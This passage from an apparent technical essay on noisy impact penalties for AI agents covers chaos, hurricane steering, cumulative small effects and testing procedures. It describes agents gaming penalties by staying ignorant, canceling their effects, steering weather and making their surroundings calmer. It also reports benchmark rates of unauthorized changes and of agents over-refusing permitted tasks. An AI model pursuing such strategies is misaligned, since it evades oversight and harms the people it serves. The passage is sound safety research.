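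But this protection depends on the agent's ignorance. If the agent measured the starting temperature a thousand times more precisely, the same movement could change the probability of an event by 50 percentage points. An agent that could forecast every hurricane would know which ten regions normal cooling exposes and which ten it spares. Its foreseeable impact would be 18 for both normal cooling and an attack, as in the same-noise comparison. A penalty on foreseeable effects can therefore also become permissive as the agent gets better at forecasting. Chaos makes this slow. If errors double every hour, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten hours.

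### Poison with unknown victims

*Low impact* objects that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the world with the agent's knowledge of it. Such a penalty might allow an agent to release poison as long as it doesn't know who the poison will hurt.

The objection is easy to answer if the agent knows how many people the poison will kill, but not which ones. Suppose it will kill ten of a town's 1,000 residents. The expected number of deaths rises by ten, and each resident's risk rises by one percentage point. A penalty on total deaths, or on the sum of the changes in individual risk, counts all ten. But a penalty on the largest change in any one person's risk would be only 0.01, and one that ignores changes below, say, five percentage points would be zero. So the designer has to include totals or add up the small changes.

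The question is harder to answer if the agent doesn't know that the substance is poisonous. A cautious agent might think there's a 1% chance it will kill all 1,000 residents, which again makes ten expected deaths. But an agent that never considers the possibility gets no penalty.

The penalty can also give the agent a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the penalty is the absolute value of the expected change in deaths, and a substance is equally likely to cause 100 deaths or prevent 100. The expected change is zero, so the agent incurs no penalty for releasing the substance. If the agent tested it first, it would learn which effect to expect, and the penalty for releasing the substance would be 100 either way. In general, if the agent is going to take an action anyway, learning more about the action's effects can raise the expected penalty but never lower it. Testing helps the agent only if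 the result might change its decision. Naiff and Goel assume that the agent doesn't tamper with its own world model, but an agent can get some of the benefit of tampering by not running a test.

One solution is to calculate the penalty with a separate model that the agent can't influence. But if the agent forecasts better than that model, it can do harm that the model doesn't predict. Krakovna raises a similar problem in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. People hold each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict, and an agent penalized by this rule might cause butterfly effects on purpose. The easiest fix she sees is to limit how well the agent models the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

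Another option is to use the agent's own forecasts for both planning and the penalty. The agent can't aim a hurricane at a city without predicting that the city will be hit, so the penalty includes every effect the agent intends. But the designer has to trust those forecasts, and the agent still has a reason to avoid tests. Perhaps the best compromise is to base the penalty on whichever of the two models predicts the larger impact, and to require certain tests before the agent acts.

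### Steering the weather with small nudges

Recent simulations suggest that some chaotic systems can be steered with very little effort, so there is some reason to worry that an agent could change the weather through small actions deliberately, and not only by accident.

Liu, Huang and Lall (2026), in *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*, worked with Edward Lorenz's model of convection. The model has three variables, and its state jumps unpredictably between two regions that look like the wings of a butterfly when plotted. At every step, their program calculated how quickly nearby states were moving apart, and if the rate was high, it looked for the smallest push that would keep the system on one wing. The program couldn't predict the result exactly, because the experimenters added random noise. It pushed at only 201 of 2,000 steps, and the system never switched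 wings. The energy of the pushes was below 0.03% of the system's energy in nearly all cases.

Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, tried something similar with Aurora, an AI weather model. They simulated a single burst of heat and moisture at two or three places where the forecast was especially sensitive. Applied seven days before landfall, the burst moved the simulated track of Hurricane Sandy by about 322 km. But the bursts warmed the air by 6.7 to 10.4 °C across their experiments, so they were small only compared with the whole atmosphere. By contrast, *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reports that small perturbations that exploit chaos can't be found reliably in "perfect model" experiments, where the planner's model matches the simulated weather exactly.

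So small inputs can have large intended effects in a very simple model, but the evidence for realistic weather is mixed. This is a reason not to measure an agent's impact by the energy it spends or the immediate change it makes. *Turning chaotic sensitivity from a bug into a feature* (2026), a blog post about this research, notes that steering a storm requires good prediction as well as sensitivity to small interventions. This supports basing the penalty on the agent's own forecasts, since an agent that can steer a storm can also predict roughly where it will go.

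### Canceling butterfly effects

Early critics of impact penalties worried more about an agent that tries to cancel its butterfly effects than about one that ignores them. Such an agent might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the agent. A same-noise comparison rewards this canceling. In the hurricane example, normal cooling gets a penalty of 18, but an agent that also steers each hurricane back to its original target gets zero. *low impact* describes an extreme case in which an agent spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would have been without the agent.

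Basing the penalty on forecasts removes much of this incentive. If an action leaves the agent's probabilities almost unchanged, there is almost nothing to cancel. The agent can also always do nothing, and if that has a penalty of zero and the task reward is between 0 and 1, it will never accept an expected penalty above 1. It would therefore take control of the weather only if that plan's penalty were below 1. The designer can prevent this by including variables in the penalty measure that are sure to change a lot if the agent builds machinery to control the weather.

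But some indirect effects are predictable, and these are harder to deal with. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a computer program ever stops. The agent may foresee that its answer proves a theorem, that the theorem leads to a new energy technology, and that the technology changes the economy. Or it may foresee that a researcher will break up with their partner because of the answer. The agent then has a reason to get the couple back together, which nobody asked it to do. Refusing to answer may not help, because the refusal could show how important the answer is.

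A designer can reduce the problem by limiting what the penalty covers. For example, the agent could work in a well-insulated box, with a penalty only for changes outside the box during the next hour. After half an hour, the designer destroys everything in the box except the written answer, and reads the answer once the hour is over. The agent then has no reason to cancel the effects of its answer, because they come too late to count. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't protect anyone from a harmful answer. It's also unclear how much the penalty adds, since most of the safety could come from the box, the short time limit and the destruction of the agent. The penalty mainly discourages the agent from breaking out during that hour, and only if breaking out has effects the agent can predict.

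### Small effects that add up

Designers may be tempted to ignore any effect that is much smaller than the noise. This is risky if the agent repeats the action. Noise partly cancels over time, but a steady push does not. If the agent adds 1 at every step and independent noise has a standard deviation of 10 per step, the total effect after $n$ steps is $n$, while the standard deviation of the total is $10\sqrt{n}$. The effect in standard deviations is therefore

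$$\frac{n}{10\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{10}$$

which reaches 2 after 400 steps. The table applies this to the robot that turns back one driver an hour.

| Hours | Drivers turned back | Standard deviation of the total count | Total variation for the total count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 400 | 200 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | almost 1 |

Suppose the penalty is zero for any hourly effect below two standard deviations, or 20 drivers. The robot could then turn back 19 drivers every hour without penalty, for a total of 7,600 after 400 hours. If each robot had its own threshold, 400 robots at separate junctions could do the same in a single hour.

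A squared penalty has a milder version of this problem. Before adding noise, the penalty is 400 for turning back 20 drivers in one hour, but 20 for turning back one driver in each of 20 hours, so the robot has a reason to spread the same harm over more time. A penalty on the difference in averages is 20 in both cases.

A threshold on the running total would catch the 400-hour case, but the stepwise inaction baseline has no running total, because each new baseline includes the drivers already turned back. The designer could add up the expected changes across all steps, or compare the whole plan with doing nothing from the start. But if later gains can cancel earlier losses in the total, the agent again has a reason to offset its effects. Adding up the absolute value of each step's expected change avoids this.

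### Incentives to change the amount of noise

The agent gains by making its surroundings more predictable if noise raises the penalty, and less predictable if noise lowers it. The table shows which incentive each measure creates.

| Measure | How the agent can lower its later penalties |
|---|---|
| Sampled penalty | Make outcomes less variable |
| Same-noise distance in a chaotic system | Make the system less sensitive, or force it back onto the baseline path |
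| Difference in averages, estimated from a few runs | Make outcomes less variable, though it gains less than with a sampled penalty |
| Total variation, Kullback–Leibler divergence or energy distance | Make outcomes more variable |
| Exact difference in averages | No gain from changing the noise, but no penalty for doing so either |
| Exact Wasserstein distance | No gain in the junction example, and changing the noise is itself penalized |

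The robot that blocked the junction and the SafeLife agents that destroyed spawners both made their surroundings less variable. *Low impact* describes the same incentive for weather. An agent that paints cars could use paint containing tiny machines that secretly build a weather-control system. The system wouldn't undo the effect of the agent's first actions on the weather, but it would stop later actions from disturbing the weather.

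In the hurricane example, a same-noise comparison gives the agent a penalty of 10 in the first season if it prevents all hurricanes and 18 if it cools normally. Under a stepwise inaction baseline with one-season rollouts, later seasons then have no hurricanes in either branch, so the penalty falls to zero. Over ten seasons, preventing hurricanes would have a total penalty of 10, compared with 180 for cooling normally. With a baseline that runs from the start, preventing them would still have a lower total, at 100. If the penalty compares probabilities instead, cooling normally has a penalty of zero, so the agent has no reason to control the weather unless the task gives it one.

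With a stepwise baseline, adding a penalty for changing the amount of noise doesn't reliably fix a noisy measure, because the agent incurs this penalty once but benefits from the change for as long as it keeps working. At the junction, an idle robot with a squared sampled penalty avoids 200 points of penalty for every hour that the road stays blocked, so an extra penalty of 10,000 for blocking it would be offset after 50 hours. It is safer to remove the noise from the measure first. The designer can then add a penalty for changes in variability if natural variation is worth protecting.

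## Testing a noisy impact measure and setting its weight

A designer can find many of these faults before training an agent, because the true impact of an action in a simulator is often known in advance. The steps below start with cases where that impact is zero and end with checks on the trained agent.

### Step 1: Compare inaction with inaction

The designer leaves the robot idle in two simulations with independent random draws and records the score. Companies that run online experiments call this an A/A test, because both groups get the same treatment. Idle pairs average 11.28 at the main road (standard deviation 8.5) and 2.26 on the side street (standard deviation 1.7). Estimating the main road's average, or floor, to within 0.5 takes about 1,160 pairs. The designer has to repeat the test in each region, because an average over the whole map would hide the difference between the two streets,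 and has to use rollouts of the same length as the penalty will use. The measure fails if the floor is large compared with the effects that matter, or if it differs between places.

Some measures also flag an effect as real when it is more than two standard errors from zero. Idle pairs should trigger the flag about 5% of the time. Karhadkar, Klys and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Variance Estimates with Relative Efficiency*, calculate that estimating a false positive rate of about 10% to within one percentage point takes around 2,500 A/A tests. They recommend dividing each difference by its estimated standard error and averaging the squares, which should give 1. In their simulations, this usually detected unreliable standard errors with half to two-thirds as many tests, because it uses the size of each difference and not just whether it exceeded the threshold. An average of 2 at the junction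 would mean that the true variance is twice the estimate, perhaps because neighboring hours share the same weather.

A measure that uses the same random draws in both simulations passes the idle test automatically, so the designer should also try a placebo, an action that can't matter, such as having the robot blink a lamp in an empty garage. In a chaotic simulator, or one with misaligned draws, the blink may get a large score even though idling gets zero. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes another kind of placebo, which keeps the real action but replaces the outcome with one that the action is known not to affect. For instance, the robot's measured effect on rainfall should be close to zero.

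A faulty measure can still pass this test. *Negative controls*, which discusses similar tests in medical research, warns that opposing biases can produce a result near zero. For example, if a learned baseline model predicts two cars too many in the morning and two too few in the evening, the errors cancel in the daily average.

### Step 2: Plant effects of known size

Next, the designer removes a fixed number of cars from one of the two simulations and checks that the average score rises to match.

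| Cars removed | Average score | Average score minus the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.31 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 13.99 | 2.71 |
| 30 | 30.17 | 18.89 |
| 50 | 50.00 | 38.72 |

The sampled penalty fails because it barely responds to small effects. Subtracting the floor doesn't fix this. With ten cars removed, the score is 13.99 and the floor is 11.28, so subtracting gives 2.71 instead of 10. The average rises by less than ten because removing cars narrows the gap in some pairs instead of widening it. With 50 cars removed, noise adds almost nothing to the score, so subtracting the floor removes part of the real effect.

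*Negative controls and how to use them* distinguishes using a control to detect a bias from using it to correct one. Idle runs detect the floor well, but correcting for it requires knowing how noise and effect combine. The designer could use the table to convert a score of 13.99 back to an effect of ten cars. But if the standard deviation is really 10.5 instead of 10, an idle robot scores 11.85, which the designer would read as an effect of 4.5 cars.

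Squared scores are easier to correct, because noise adds a fixed 200 to their average. With 1,000 pairs, subtracting 200 from the average and taking the square root estimates the ten-car effect with a standard error of about 0.6. A one-car effect raises the average by only 1, which is hard to detect when the average has a standard error of about 9. Averaging the signed differences from the same pairs is simpler and more precise, with a standard error of 0.45 for either effect.

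Another common idea is to ignore scores below a threshold. For a single pair of runs, 95% of idle scores are below 27.7. With that threshold, the measure flags a robot that turns back ten drivers only 11% of the time, and one that turns back 30 drivers 56% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 14.1 raises the rate for the ten-driver robot to 43%, but the measure then also flags an idle robot 32% of the time. If the program first averages 100 runs per arm, the threshold for 5% false alarms drops to 2.8, and the measure flags the ten-driver robot almost every time. It still flags a one-driver robot only 11% of the time. Small effects below the threshold can also add up.

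In software, a planted effect can be something extra that a program does. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SINGED*, gave language-model agents ordinary tasks, such as redacting a document, and a choice of three programs for each. All three produced the same output, but one also had a forbidden effect, such as transmitting data or writing outside its folder. Before testing any agent, Xu and colleagues ran every program and rejected the task unless the outputs matched and only the planted program triggered the forbidden event. In the experiment that randomized the order of the programs, agents ran the planted one in 27 of 60 trials when it was listed first. Every output was correct, so a measure based only on outputs would have scored all 27 as harmless.

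### Step 3: Rank a quiet harm against a noisy harmless action

The two routes from the earlier example make a good test. The robot turns back three drivers on the quiet side street and affects nobody on the noisy main road, so the side street should get the higher impact score. The designer should repeat the whole estimate many times and count how often the ranking is right.

With one pair of outcomes per route, the side street gets the higher score about 19% of the time. With 22 runs per arm, its expected squared score is just about the higher of the two, but a single estimate still ranks the routes wrongly about a third of the time. With 100, a single estimate ranks them correctly about 96% of the time.

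### Step 4: Change the background noise

The designer now keeps the planted effect at ten cars and changes only the standard deviation of the traffic. The score should stay the same.

| Measure | $\sigma = 2$ | $\sigma = 10$ | $\sigma = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute difference | 10.00 | 13.99 | 23.96 |
| Expected squared difference | 108 | 300 | 900 |
| Energy distance | 15.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
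| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Difference in averages | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the penalty rises or falls with the noise, the agent has a reason to change how noisy its surroundings are. The planted effect has to be a fixed number of cars. If the designer instead removes 10% of the traffic, and busier roads are noisier, the effect grows with the noise.

### Setting the weight

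The designer should set the weight $\beta$ after these tests, because no weight can fix a measure that ranks actions wrongly. Suppose each delivery is worth 5 points and the designer wants the robot to refuse any delivery that turns back more than five drivers. If the measure were exact, $\beta$ would be 1.

The simplest way to use a noisy score is as a gate. Before each delivery on the main road, the program draws one pair of outcomes and cancels the delivery if $\beta$ times the score is more than 5.

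| $\beta$ | Harmless deliveries canceled | Deliveries turning back 30 drivers that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 92% |

Lowering the weight reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Averaging 100 runs per arm before taking the absolute value reduces both, to below 0.1% at a weight of 1.

A trained agent has a similar problem, although it responds to expected scores instead of single ones. Overman and Bayati prove a lower limit for the weight. If no action earns more than $B$ points above the safe default, and every harmful action scores at least $\kappa$, a weight of $B/\kappa$ is enough to prevent all the harm. Noise adds an upper limit, because the agent will do a harmless job that is worth $r$ points and scores $f$ only if the weight is below $r/f$. For the deliveries, $B$ and $r$ are both 5. The table assumes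 that a robot which refuses a job waits in a depot where its penalty is zero.

| | Side street, $\sigma = 2$ | Main road, $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a harmless delivery | 2.26 | 11.28 |
| Expected score when five drivers turn back | 5.09 | 11.98 |
| Weights that allow the first and prevent the second | 0.98 to 2.2 | 0.417 to 0.443 |

The two ranges don't overlap. A weight of 1, tuned on the side street, stops every delivery on the main road. If the weight is instead tuned on the main road, to 0.43, the robot can turn back 11 drivers on the side street for a 5-point delivery. If some main-road deliveries are worth only 4 points, no weight works even on the main road, because the robot would refuse harmless 4-point deliveries at any weight above 0.354.

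Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues point out that this can jump from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. On the main road, a designer who halves the weight from 1 to 0.5 gets no deliveries. Halving it again to 0.25 produces a robot that will turn back up to 18 drivers per delivery. If the impact measure is a difference in averages from 100 runs per arm, any weight between about 1 and 4.4 works on both streets.

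The same problem appears in trained SafeLife agents. *SafeLife 1.0* describes a weight of 1 as a good compromise between performance and safety on boards without spawners, but on boards with spawners the same weight produced the passive and destructive pruning agent described earlier.

If conditions keep changing, the designer can adjust the weight while the agent is running. Overman and Bayati use the rule

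$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of harm, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. They compared this with a fixed weight in a grid world where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. Both agents used the attainable-utility penalty and harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps. The agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed weight, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points against 1.3). In a winter test of 70 steps, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33 steps in a row. The agent with the adjustable weight explored almost twice as many cells, but also did more harm in that test, 55 against 19.

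This rule needs a separate and fairly reliable way to detect harm after each action. Overman and Bayati show that errors that average to zero matter less over time, but the errors from a noise floor don't average to zero. If background noise triggers the harm detector on 30% of steps and the acceptable rate is 10%, the weight keeps rising even after the agent has stopped acting.

### Step 5: Check what the trained agent does about noise

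A low impact score after training may only mean that the agent has made its surroundings calmer, moved somewhere calm or stopped working.

The designer checks for the first of these by switching the agent off and repeating the idle test in the world it has left behind. At the junction, measuring traffic for 100 hours before training and 100 hours after gives the ratio of the two standard deviations to within about 10%, which is precise enough to show whether the robot has halved the variation. In SafeLife, the designer can count the surviving spawners.

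The designer can test whether the agent avoids noisy places by offering it two harmless routes with the same reward, one quiet and one noisy. An agent trained without a penalty should get the same choice, since the quiet route may be easier for other reasons. If only the penalized agent prefers the quiet route, the noise floor is probably still affecting its choice.

An agent that has stopped acting is easy to spot if the tests include tasks it can do without harm. The designer should compare how many of these tasks it completes with how many an unpenalized agent completes. The comparison should cover several penalty weights, because the most destructive SafeLife agents had intermediate weights.

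### Repeated and paired tests of language-model agents

Language-model agents add noise even if nothing else in their environment changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely token, didn't remove the variation. Two such runs were identical for 93 tokens before one continued with "search" and the other with "check", and only the second solved the problem. An office simulation with language models as colleagues can therefore have a noise floor even at temperature zero.

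Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents 80% of the time takes 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) similarly concludes that a few attempts are enough to pick out a good piece of work, but ranking agents takes tens of runs.

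*Task Success Is Not Enough*, an evaluation of side effects, ran each model only once per task, so its error ranges cover the choice of tasks but not variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unauthorized changes in 12.4% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13.4%. The difference is two tasks out of 201, which a second run could easily reverse. Telling agents to ask for confirmation had a larger effect. It cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% for three models, but they also met the user's goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often.

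In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) used both repeated and paired runs. They tested 12 models on 375 tasks in a simulated company, three times each. Every task in which an action was forbidden had a twin in which it was allowed. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in force in the first task and takes effect later in its twin. An agent that always refuses looks safe on the first task but fails the second.

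Across all models, agents avoided the forbidden action in 88.0% of runs and completed the permitted task in 90.4%, but they got both halves of a pair right only 79.1% of the time. GPT 6 Astra avoided 99.1% of forbidden actions but left 15.8% of permitted tasks unfinished. Gemini 4 avoided 98.2% and left only 5.8% unfinished. Zhao and Lin calculated error ranges by resampling whole tasks, because three runs of the same task are not independent.

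They also ran versions of the placebo and planted-effect tests. In a separate set of 28 tasks, changing irrelevant details such as names and the order of records lowered the rate of correct pairs by 1 point, within the 5-point margin they had set beforehand. They tested the scoring program on 284 cases designed to fool it. It scored 178 correctly at first and 266 after they added checks for harm to the permitted tasks.

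Each run of the benchmark starts from the same company records, so much of the randomness probably comes from the models. To test an impact penalty there, a designer could add simulated colleagues who edit records at random, and run an idle agent alongside each pair of tasks to measure the penalty that background noise alone produces.
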